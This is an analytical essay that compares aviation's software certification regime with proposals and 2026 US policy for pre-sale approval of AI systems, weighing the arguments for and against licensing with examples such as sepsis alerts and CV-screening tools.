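To calculate the probability of a runaway, engineers need failure rates for the parts. They can estimate the rate for a relay or a motor by counting how many break in service. They can't do the same for a program, because software does not wear out. If the trim program contains a mistake, it goes wrong whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur, and otherwise works correctly. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part working as intended. An error, such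 as a mistake in the requirements or the code, can cause failures but does not count as one.

Exhaustive testing was the traditional way to catch errors in a system, and it may still work for simple equipment. The FAA accepts that complex systems can't be tested this way, either because nobody can identify every state or because the tests would be too many to run. Manufacturers instead use development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The more harm a malfunction could cause, the more rigorous this work must be. Development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect).

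The target of 10⁻⁹ therefore applies to the failure condition, here the unstopped runaway. In the fault tree, the sensor, relay and motor each have an estimated failure rate, but the software has a level instead. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns that a level does not imply a failure rate and that safety engineers must not use it as one. Nobody has shown by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and no practical test programme could show this.

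Engineers calculate the probability of hardware failures and their combinations in flight control, but for the software, aviation relies on evidence about how carefully people developed and checked it. People who recommend aviation as a model for AI often overlook this distinction. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the 10⁻⁹ target for flight control as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for highly complex systems, and proposes that AI regulators do likewise. The proposal may have other merits, but this precedent is weaker than it looks because the calculation doesn't cover software, the part most like an AI system.

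### From the hazard to the program

ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, connects the hazard assessment to the software. SAE International publishes the guideline, and its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives non-binding advice on applying it. Under the guideline, the trim function is level A because a runaway could be catastrophic. Engineers then choose an architecture and assign a level to each piece of hardware and software. If the command computer and the monitor are independent, the guideline can allow level B for both, because an accident would require an error in each.

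The engineers also write system requirements, such as "cut power to the motor within half a second of a disagreement". They have to validate these, which means checking that they are the right requirements, and later verify that the system meets them. As the design changes, the safety team uses the methods of ARP4761A to check whether it still meets its targets, and adds requirements if it doesn't.

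Validation matters because software developers work from the requirements they receive. They can correctly implement a mistaken requirement, as happened on Boeing's 737 MAX.

DO-178C then applies to the software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011, and both the FAA and EASA accept it as a means of compliance. It sets objectives and mostly leaves the methods to the developer. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the check.

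| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

At level D, developers write high-level requirements, test the program against them and keep its versions under control. Reviewers can largely treat the program as a black box. At level C, developers also break the high-level requirements down into low-level ones, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, and reviewers check the requirements, the design and the source code. Level B adds seven objectives and requires much more independent checking. Level A adds only two more, so most of the extra rigour at the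 top comes from stricter test coverage and independent checking.

Developers must also maintain traceability, meaning that they can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds a line of code that moves the stabiliser and nobody can identify the requirement behind it, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

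Testers write their tests from the requirements, without looking to the code for the right answer. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose the trim program runs the motor if either the computer or the pilot commands it and the cutout switch is off:

run = (computer OR pilot) AND NOT cutout

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every instruction at least once, and a single test in which the motor runs may be enough for this one. Decision coverage also requires the whole expression to evaluate as true in one test and false in another. Two tests with the cutout off achieve that, one in which the computer commands movement and one in which there is no command. The tests could therefore satisfy the coverage measure for level B without ever operating the cutout switch.

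Level A closes this gap with modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers have to show that each input can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Test | Computer commands | Pilot commands | Cutout | Motor runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Off | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Off | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Off | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | On | No |

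Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the computer's command, tests 2 and 3 only in the pilot's, and tests 1 and 4 only in the cutout. A decision with n inputs usually needs about n + 1 tests of this kind, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 20 inputs, that is about 21 tests instead of more than a million.

Tests can cover all of the existing code even if the programmer forgot to write the cutout. Finding that omission means checking the code against the requirement, which is why DO-178C also calls for reviews and requirements-based tests.

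Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that all this assumes somebody has explicitly specified the system's behaviour, so that engineers can trace and test it. For a sepsis alert based on machine learning, developers could write the top-level requirement, such as detecting nine cases in ten, but not the low-level requirements from which a programmer would write the code.

The hazard assessment should transfer more easily to AI systems. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. A hospital could draw up a similar list for a sepsis alert without understanding the model's parameters.

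### Tests and certificates

Engineers also have to check their analysis against real equipment. Laboratories shake, heat and freeze the trim computer and expose it to simulated lightning. Engineers then connect it to real actuators on a ground rig and introduce faults. In flight, test pilots can let a simulated trim runaway continue for an agreed reaction time before they respond, to see whether they can still control the aeroplane.

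Such tests mainly check the assumptions in the hazard analysis, such as whether the runaway is as severe as the engineers thought. They cannot confirm the smallest probabilities, because they cover far fewer than a billion flying hours. US rules generally require at least 150 hours of flying to show that the aeroplane functions reliably, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine.

The test aircraft must match the design, because testing a different motor would show little about the one in the design. The FAA issues the type certificate once it has found that the design complies and has no unsafe features. It relies on the manufacturer's own staff for part of this work. To get a production certificate, the manufacturer must show that its quality system will produce aeroplanes that match the approved design, including the version of the trim software. Each finished aeroplane has its own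 airworthiness certificate, which stays in effect only while the operator maintains the aeroplane as the rules require.

### After the aeroplane enters service

In the United States, the holder of the type certificate must report certain failures and defects, including flight control malfunctions that interfere with normal control, to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. In Europe the deadline is 72 hours. If an unsafe condition is likely to exist in other aircraft of the type, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change the aircraft, or limit how airlines use them. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply with the directive.

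Authorities can act quickly. In late 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a pilot command, and Airbus found that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in a flight control computer. Within about a month of the incident, EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before returning them to normal service. The problem involved roughly 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a return to an earlier software version.

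Accident investigators work separately from the certifying authority. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes to prevent further accidents and does not assign legal blame. It can criticise the FAA's rules but cannot change them. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads of the nut on its stabiliser trim screw had worn away. The NTSB attributed the wear to inadequate lubrication, but it also criticised the lack of any backup to prevent a catastrophe if those threads were lost. In 2002 it recommended that the FAA revise the certification rules to deal with failures from wear.

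The FAA says its 2024 rule addresses that recommendation and three others, two of which, on rudders and jammed controls, date from 1999. To address wear, the rule requires manufacturers, among other things, to put critical maintenance tasks in the section of the maintenance instructions that sets mandatory limits. The FAA can ground a fleet within days, but it took more than two decades to change the general rule, and the new rule applies mainly to new designs.

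### What the safety record shows

The risk of death on a commercial flight has fallen roughly fortyfold since the 1970s. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that it was 1 in 350,000 per passenger boarding in 1968–1977 and about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The safety record for software looks even better. Levy and Perl report that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but it depends on a narrow definition of failure that excludes software correctly carrying out a bad requirement. It is also weak evidence of how many errors remain in certified programs, because they run alongside monitors and backups, and pilots can often switch them off.

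Certification alone does not explain the wider improvement in safety. EASA attributes safety to a combination of equipment design, crew training and licensing, and operating procedures, and notes that crew performance and error were significant factors in most accidents involving large aeroplanes. There is no comparable fleet of uncertified airliners, so nobody can cleanly separate these effects.

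The derivation of 10⁻⁹ gives a rough limit on how much section 25.1309 could have reduced accidents. If system failures caused about a tenth of serious accidents, then preventing all of those accidents would have cut the old rate only from ten per 10 million flight hours to nine. Most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, including the certification rules for structures, engines and handling.

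## The case for an aviation-style approval of AI

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, retells a case from 1937 that illustrates most of the argument for approval before sale. An American drug company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common medicine for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors recovered the last of it. The next year, Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new product.

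### What advocates expect approval to do

The parents who bought the medicine had no way to detect the poison. Buyers of AI systems are often in a similar position. A hospital can watch a vendor demonstrate a sepsis alert, but it can't see which patients the developer left out of the tests, and the patients don't choose the alert. Salvador argues that AI developers know far more about their models' safety than the public does and are not very forthcoming about it. Requiring approval before sale gives them a reason to share what they know.

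No fine or lawsuit could help the people who had already died. Advocates also worry that the most capable AI models could cause harm that no recall could stop. A trained model is in effect a file of parameters, and anyone who steals a copy can use the model as if they had trained it. Salvador therefore wants developers to obtain approval before training a model as well as before releasing it.

The drug company skipped the toxicity test because no law required one. Competition can push AI developers to skimp on testing too, and Salvador cites a press report that OpenAI pressed its safety staff to rush tests to meet a launch date. Developers also keep most of the reward from a release while other people bear most of the risk. An approval requirement would make every competitor run the tests they might otherwise skip, and would give them all a reason to invest in better ones.

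The drug analogy is imperfect because many AI risks have no test as dependable as the toxicity tests chemists had in 1937. Because those tests existed, a regulator at the time would have known what to ask for.

Salvador also cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a design the FAA had certified.

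### Levy and Perl: a failure rate fixed in advance

Levy and Perl want to separate the political question of how much risk is acceptable from the technical question of whether a system stays within that limit. A provider using internal control answers both questions alone.

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority sets and publishes two parameters. The first, δ, is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The second, ε, is the input domain, meaning the variations the system must cope with, such as different phrasing or sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where regulators implicitly accept some deaths in return for mobility.

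In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test called RoMA, which slightly alters inputs that the model handled correctly and estimates how often the model's answer changes. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing the model's parameters. Because a bad result would invalidate the certificate, the certificate is much easier to disprove than a description of a company's procedures.

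Their example is a camera system that triggers emergency braking. They borrow aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If condition i is present for a share ωᵢ of the time, the developer has to show that

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Suppose, for illustration, that glare is present 5% of the time, scratches 1% of the time and noise always. The authority could then allow failure rates of 4 × 10⁻⁹ in glare, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with scratches and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise, which add up to 10⁻⁹ when weighted by how often each condition occurs. Developers would have a separate target for each condition, with looser targets for rarer conditions.

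The example is a proof of concept without measurements from a real system. The target is a rate per hour, but the test produces a probability per image, and a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. The test also starts from images the model got right, so a pedestrian it consistently misses would not count as a failure. For a sepsis alert, the authority would need a separate limit on missed patients.

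Choosing δ would also be difficult. Aviation regulators started from a historical accident rate, whereas Levy and Perl acknowledge that some AI uses have neither an accident record nor public agreement on a tolerable failure rate. Even so, the first stage seems the more valuable part of the proposal, because it makes a public body answerable for δ and would work with other tests.

### Salvador: a type certificate for AI models

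Salvador deals only with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). No model had reached that threshold in 2024. The process would have five phases, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

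| Phase | Main work | What the agency must accept before the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Developer and agency discuss the project informally | Report of planned computing |
| Before training | Developer describes the model, predicts its abilities at points during training, and secures its data centres | Application for authority to train |
| Training | Agency compares the predictions with results, and both sides plan the safety tests | List of requirements, test plan and finished model |
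| Showing compliance | Developer runs the tests, and the agency repeats a sample with full access to the model | Evidence that the model meets every requirement |
| After release | Developer retests the model and reports incidents, and the agency inspects | None, but the agency can suspend or revoke approval |

Developers would have good reason to predict a model's abilities accurately, because overestimating them would mean paying for unnecessary security, and the agency might pause training if they underestimated them. It could do so, for example, if a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and still seemed likely to improve a lot. Aircraft certification has no equivalent, because an airliner does not gain unexpected abilities while it is being built.

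The list of requirements is Salvador's version of the certification basis. Aviation's requirements can be very specific. For example, once a twin-engined airliner reaches 400 feet during take-off, its available climb gradient must be at least 1.2%. Salvador suggests that a model for public use might similarly need a low enough rate of harmful answers on a standard bias test. Unlike a climb gradient, which directly measures something the regulator cares about, a bias test score is only indirect evidence of how the model will treat real users. Salvador does not attempt a full list, which would probably be longer than the report itself, and considers writing one to be among the main obstacles.

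### Anthropic: outside evaluators and a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA, with mandatory third-party tests and a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He argued that it was no longer enough for developers to disclose their safety practices. He had earlier considered detailed rules premature, since nobody knew what form the risks would take, but changed his mind after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's summary page, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic would itself have to follow the rules it proposes.

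Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of Salvador's, but the financial conditions exclude small companies, even one that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

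The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Developers test their models for each risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator then reviews the unredacted report, with access to the most capable models, and publishes the review. Anthropic warns that companies may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

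The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking releases, and it gives lawmakers several options. Under one, the agency could block a release only for listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Under another, it would have to go to court first.

More importantly, a new model can go on sale under the framework without prior approval, unlike an airliner. The developer publishes a report on the model's abilities and risks when it is released, and the government has to find grounds to intervene. Anthropic prefers limits on the agency because it fears arbitrary or politically biased decisions. But governments may intervene whether or not a law sets out how. Within days of the essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models,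 as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a system closer to the FAA's. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the government would set minimum standards, test models and inspect developers itself from the start. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group accepts that private assessors might gradually take over, but only with government approval.

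### Which parts of aviation the proposals copy

| Aviation feature | Levy and Perl | Salvador | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority settles requirements before the tests | Yes | Yes, with the developer | Partly; developers write their own safety frameworks |
| Approval before release | Certificate required | Yes, by a public agency | No, but the agency may block or restrict models |
| Graded development assurance | No | No, but the agency reviews training plans | No |
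| Incident reporting | None of its own | Yes, including near misses | Yes, within 15 days |
| Independent accident investigator | No | No | No |
| New assessment after changes | Full retest | Retest of a sample | New report if risks rise materially |

Levy and Perl deliberately replace development assurance with their test. The result is lopsided because they keep aviation's numerical target but drop the evidence aviation relies on for software.

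Anthropic's 15-day deadline for incident reports is far longer than aviation's one to three days. Its definition of an incident is also narrow on loss of control, which counts only if it causes death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *The Frontier Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition but omits that condition. This is closer to aviation practice, in which manufacturers report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was hurt.

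The lack of an independent investigator is harder to excuse, since creating one requires no new science. Without a counterpart to the NTSB, an agency that had approved a harmful AI model might investigate its own decision. Anthropic proposes mandatory reviews with public reports after major biological incidents, but no equivalent for AI incidents.

### Institutions that do not exist yet

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a framework that OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic's. OpenAI proposed a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and developers could release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline. Khan concluded that most of what the regime would need "has yet to be built", including agreed test methods, a definition of severe risk and qualified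 assessors.

Much of this criticism also applies to Anthropic's framework. Anthropic says that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Khan also finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, which correspond closely to two of Anthropic's four risks. Lawmakers could require tests for these risks years before anyone could clearly pass or fail them. However, there are only about five frontier developers, and Khan suggests that a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry.

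### What applies to hiring tools and medical devices

Salvador and Anthropic focus on general models, not the products other companies build with them. Salvador's agency would certify a model without assessing a CV-screening tool based on it, and Anthropic's four risks don't include discrimination in hiring. Amodei worries more about too much regulation than too little in fields that AI speeds up, such as medicine, but he is referring to new drugs and doesn't discuss diagnostic software.

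The advocates' argument about information carries over best to high-risk systems. Rejected job applicants can't inspect the hiring tool, and the employer learns little from experience because it never sees how they would have performed. A hospital can learn more, because it can compare a sepsis alert's warnings with later diagnoses. The argument about irreversible harm is weaker here than for a stolen model, which nobody can withdraw. A missed case of sepsis can kill, but the hospital can switch off the alert before it misses another case.

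The AI Act already requires providers to test and document high-risk systems, so the argument about evidence also needs adjusting. For hiring tools, the Act gives no outside body the power to reject that evidence before sale. Salvador's answer depends on a computing threshold that leaves the agency only a few models to examine, and no such filter exists for the many small systems in Annex III.

Levy and Perl do have such systems in mind, and regulators could repeat their automated test fairly cheaply. But their certificate does not cover fairness, the main concern in hiring. Their first stage looks more useful for sepsis alerts and grid controllers, where an authority could publish failure limits for a class of products without approving each one.

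## The case against approval before sale

Opponents of approval before sale say that it can cause deaths, because some people die while a regulator is still examining a product that would have saved them. They say these deaths are much harder to count than the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, to which Congress responded within a year.

### Deaths from delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, illustrates the argument with beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until the 1970s.

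Opponents blame this on the regulator's incentives. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* explains that a regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by withholding a good one. The first mistake produces identifiable victims and angry hearings, while hardly anyone notices the second. Econlib, an economics website, quotes a former FDA commissioner who said that Congress had criticised the agency's approvals at more hearings than his staff could count. An AI authority would probably face the same pressure. If an approved alert missed a child's sepsis, newspapers would report it, but they would not report the deaths at a hospital still waiting for an alert.

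Delay can also discourage companies from developing a product at all. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, new American drugs entered human testing in the late 1970s at half the rate of the preceding decade.

### Where the drug figures come from

The best-known death tolls rest on a simple multiplication:

deaths from delay = lives the drug saves per year × years of delay

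The drug researcher Louis Lasagna estimated that a seven-year delay to beta blockers led to 119,000 American deaths, or 17,000 a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*. Econlib (2017) estimates that a delay of about three years to misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar drugs, led to between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths, based on the drug saving 8,000 to 15,000 lives a year. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites a 1985 estimate that delay alone had led to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

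These calculations in effect assume that patients would have started taking the drug as soon as it was available. They also include only drugs that turned out to work, and omit the people a faster agency would have harmed by approving bad ones. The Cato handbook's figure for the cancer drug interleukin-2 is weaker still, because it counts the 25,000 Americans who died of kidney cancer in the three and a half years before approval, although the drug helps only a minority of patients.

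The figures are also old. The Competitive Enterprise Institute puts the FDA's average review time at seven months in 1962, 30 months in 1967 and over 32 months at the end of the 1980s. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that the faster access that followed saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its extreme upper bound for the harm, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, is about 56,000 life-years. These estimates are rough because the paper converts economic gains into health benefits instead of counting patients. But it considers both kinds of mistake, delaying good drugs and approving unsafe ones, and even its lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times its highest estimate of the harm.

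This is good evidence against slow approval but much weaker evidence against requiring approval at all, because the FDA kept its veto throughout. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that the fees also risk giving companies leverage over the FDA, because the agency must regularly submit its budget to the companies it reviews.

### Do the figures transfer to AI?

The Out of Control essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay current. The comparison exaggerates the delay regulators cause, since the drug figure runs from discovery to registration. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. Still, a six-month wait would use up about half the life of a model that its developer replaces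 every year.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many products are bad and how long a bad one would stay in use. Suppose that a share p of new sepsis alerts do more harm than good. A good alert saves B lives a year and a bad one costs H. Approval takes T years and catches every bad alert. Without approval, hospitals would take W years to notice a bad alert and remove it. Approval then saves lives overall if

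p × H × W > (1 − p) × B × T

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of alerts are bad (p), a bad alert causes 40 deaths a year (H), a good alert saves 100 lives a year (B), and approval delays each product by half a year (T). The delay leads to an average of 40 deaths per product, while approval saves an average of 8 lives for each year that a bad alert would have stayed in use. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if hospitals would take more than five years to notice a bad alert. If half of all alerts are bad, that threshold drops to 15 months.

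For beta blockers, clinical trials eventually supplied a value for B, but few AI products have one. AI Now argues that AI policy has concentrated on harm and rarely asked for proof of benefit, whereas drug companies had to provide that proof to enter the market. Delaying the sale of a sepsis alert leads to deaths only if the alert works, and finding that out requires testing.

Approval before sale is easier to defend for the CV-screening tool. A delay costs employers some money, because recruiters can keep reading CVs themselves, but a biased tool could stay in use for many years before anyone noticed.

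### Large companies and China

Approval costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. If approval costs €500,000 (an invented figure), a vendor with 500 hospital customers has to recover €1,000 from each, while a start-up with ten has to recover €50,000 from each.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson make a political version of this argument in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that established companies help to write the first rules and gain from any rule that raises their rivals' costs. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons argues that licensing also makes products more alike, which leaves companies fewer ways to compete.

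David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, makes the same charge against Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He calls Amodei's proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

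Such exemptions make sense for frontier models, which are very expensive to train. They suit high-risk systems poorly, because a sepsis alert from a ten-person company can harm a hospital's patients as much as one from Google. The argument that approval favors incumbents is therefore stronger against approval of medical software and hiring tools than against the frontier proposals that Sacks attacks. AI Now is more sympathetic to approval but accepts that the FDA's requirements hinder competition. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may even depend on an industry having few firms, since a regulator can keep track of them.

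Sacks also says that approval queues would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn answers that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, although a labelling duty is much lighter than approval. Sacks's argument is most plausible for frontier models with military uses. Delaying a hospital's sepsis alert system is unlikely to affect the balance of power, and a rule that applies at the point of sale also binds Chinese vendors. Thierer and Chilson expect developers to take their work to countries with lighter rules, and this commercial risk is more realistic.

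### Software with no single function

A motor that tilts an airliner's stabiliser has one job, whereas a general-purpose AI model can draft contracts, write malware or sort CVs. A language model can also receive an almost unlimited range of inputs, unlike a drug, which has fixed chemical properties. Lyons distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot even list what might happen. He concludes that a certificate of safety for a general-purpose model would give mostly false comfort.

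Carpenter and Ezell, who don't oppose approval in principle, find some of the same problems. Drug approval works partly because the regulator can identify the product and the company, observe the trials and look for known harms. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger that researchers know how to measure. Frontier AI products are harder to define, their harms are less well understood, and several organisations may share in building and running a system.

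AI Now's study finds that the FDA's approach transfers best to AI built for a particular use, where an assessor can check whether the product is safe and effective. For general models, it suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to the sepsis alert, which has one task and a short list of possible failures. A CV-screening tool built on a general model is harder to assess, because its vendor may know little about how another company trained that model. AI Now therefore wants developers to document their general models and training data.

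Thierer and Chilson also recommend examining AI one use at a time, which is roughly how Annex III of the AI Act works. Yet they reject the Act's pre-sale conformity assessments, partly because developers update systems weekly or even daily, so an audit may be out of date before it is finished. They also argue that auditors have to weigh accuracy against privacy and other values, and that there is no scientific way to determine the right ranking. This second argument is weaker than they suggest, because someone has to rank those values anyway, and without a public rule the vendor does it.

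Both the 2023 article and the 2026 essay also raise free speech concerns. The essay argues that requiring official permission for software that generates text could violate the US Constitution. This objection has little bearing on a program that charges batteries.

### Lawsuits and recalls

Instead of requiring approval before sale, Thierer and Chilson would rely on consumer protection law and on the agencies that already oversee particular products and can recall unsafe ones. Relying on existing agencies may change less for medical software than it seems to, because the FDA already reviews many devices before sale. The Out of Control essay favours voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats.

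Lyons puts more weight on lawsuits. Each case would show which uses of AI cause injury, and industry standards would develop from the results. He also cites Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic discovered the model's hacking abilities in its own tests and kept them from the public, though no law required it to. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same model.

Lawsuits deter a company only if victims can show that it harmed them. Suppose a CV-screening tool cuts older applicants' chances of reaching the recruiter from 6% to 3%. Out of 1,000 older applicants, the tool rejects 970, of whom 940 would have been rejected without the bias. Each rejected applicant therefore has about a 3% chance of being one of the 30 rejected because of it, so hardly anyone could prove individual harm. Statistics can support a discrimination claim for the group, but only if somebody obtains the tool's scores.

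When a system misses a case of sepsis, it is similarly hard to prove that the error caused the patient's death, because the patient might have died even with a timely warning. The cause of a blackout is usually easier to trace, but a small software vendor could not pay for the damage. AI Now describes proving liability and causation as a significant barrier for AI, and says large technology companies treat fines as a routine expense.

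Recalls also have limits. AI Now found that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market. Before then, a company can't earn anything from the drug without satisfying the agency. AI Now also credits doctors and insurers, who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA should not have approved. A hospital can similarly reject a poor sepsis alert, but a job applicant can't opt out of the employer's software.

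AI Now warns that approval can become "check-box certification" that distracts from enforcing existing law. Carpenter and Ezell observe that many governments already combine the two approaches. The documents a company prepares for an assessment can later help a court or regulator. Khan describes OpenAI's framework as one that combines evaluation before release with liability for severe harm.

### How the United States regulates cars

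Cars are dangerous, yet Americans buy them without government approval of the design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, with set test procedures, for features such as brakes and crash protection. The manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the standards, attaches a label to each one and starts selling. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints and can order a recall for any safety defect, even in a part that no standard covers. The manufacturer must then normally fix the defect free of charge. In Europe, by contrast, an authority approves each type of car before sale.

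NHTSA's regime for cars is closer to the AI Act's internal control than to a free market. But its standards generally specify measurable results, whereas the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Car crashes also leave wreckage and police reports, which help investigators find patterns.

Despite these advantages, recalls can come very late. Some General Motors cars had ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and the company took about a decade to recall them after its engineers first noticed the fault. Its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. Self-certification can also hold back new technology if the standards don't fit it. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that NHTSA's standards for vehicle controls assume a human driver and so obstruct autonomous vehicles.

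### The American position in 2026

The US government briefly considered requiring approval for advanced AI models in the spring of 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said it might allow their release only once they had been "proven safe", like a drug. On 2 June, President Trump instead signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a longer period, which companies feared would delay their products.

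Section 3(c) of the executive order is narrower than the ban on an "FDA for AI" described in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. It states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The voluntary scheme therefore can't serve as a legal basis for licensing, but the clause doesn't repeal powers under other laws or stop Congress from creating a licensing system.

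Ten days later, the government used another power and applied export controls to two Anthropic models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that companies could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A request is not a legal veto, but "de facto licensing" is a plausible description. This is awkward for opponents of licensing, because companies had to wait for permission from officials who had published no requirements. Small companies may not have gained either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports discontent among smaller AI labs over the unpublished framework that followed in August.

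On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for over frontier models. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the arrangement. The accord acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

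According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors may therefore start work before there are minimum standards to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. The accord covers only frontier models, so it leaves the sepsis alert to the FDA and adds no assessment before sale for the CV-screening tool.

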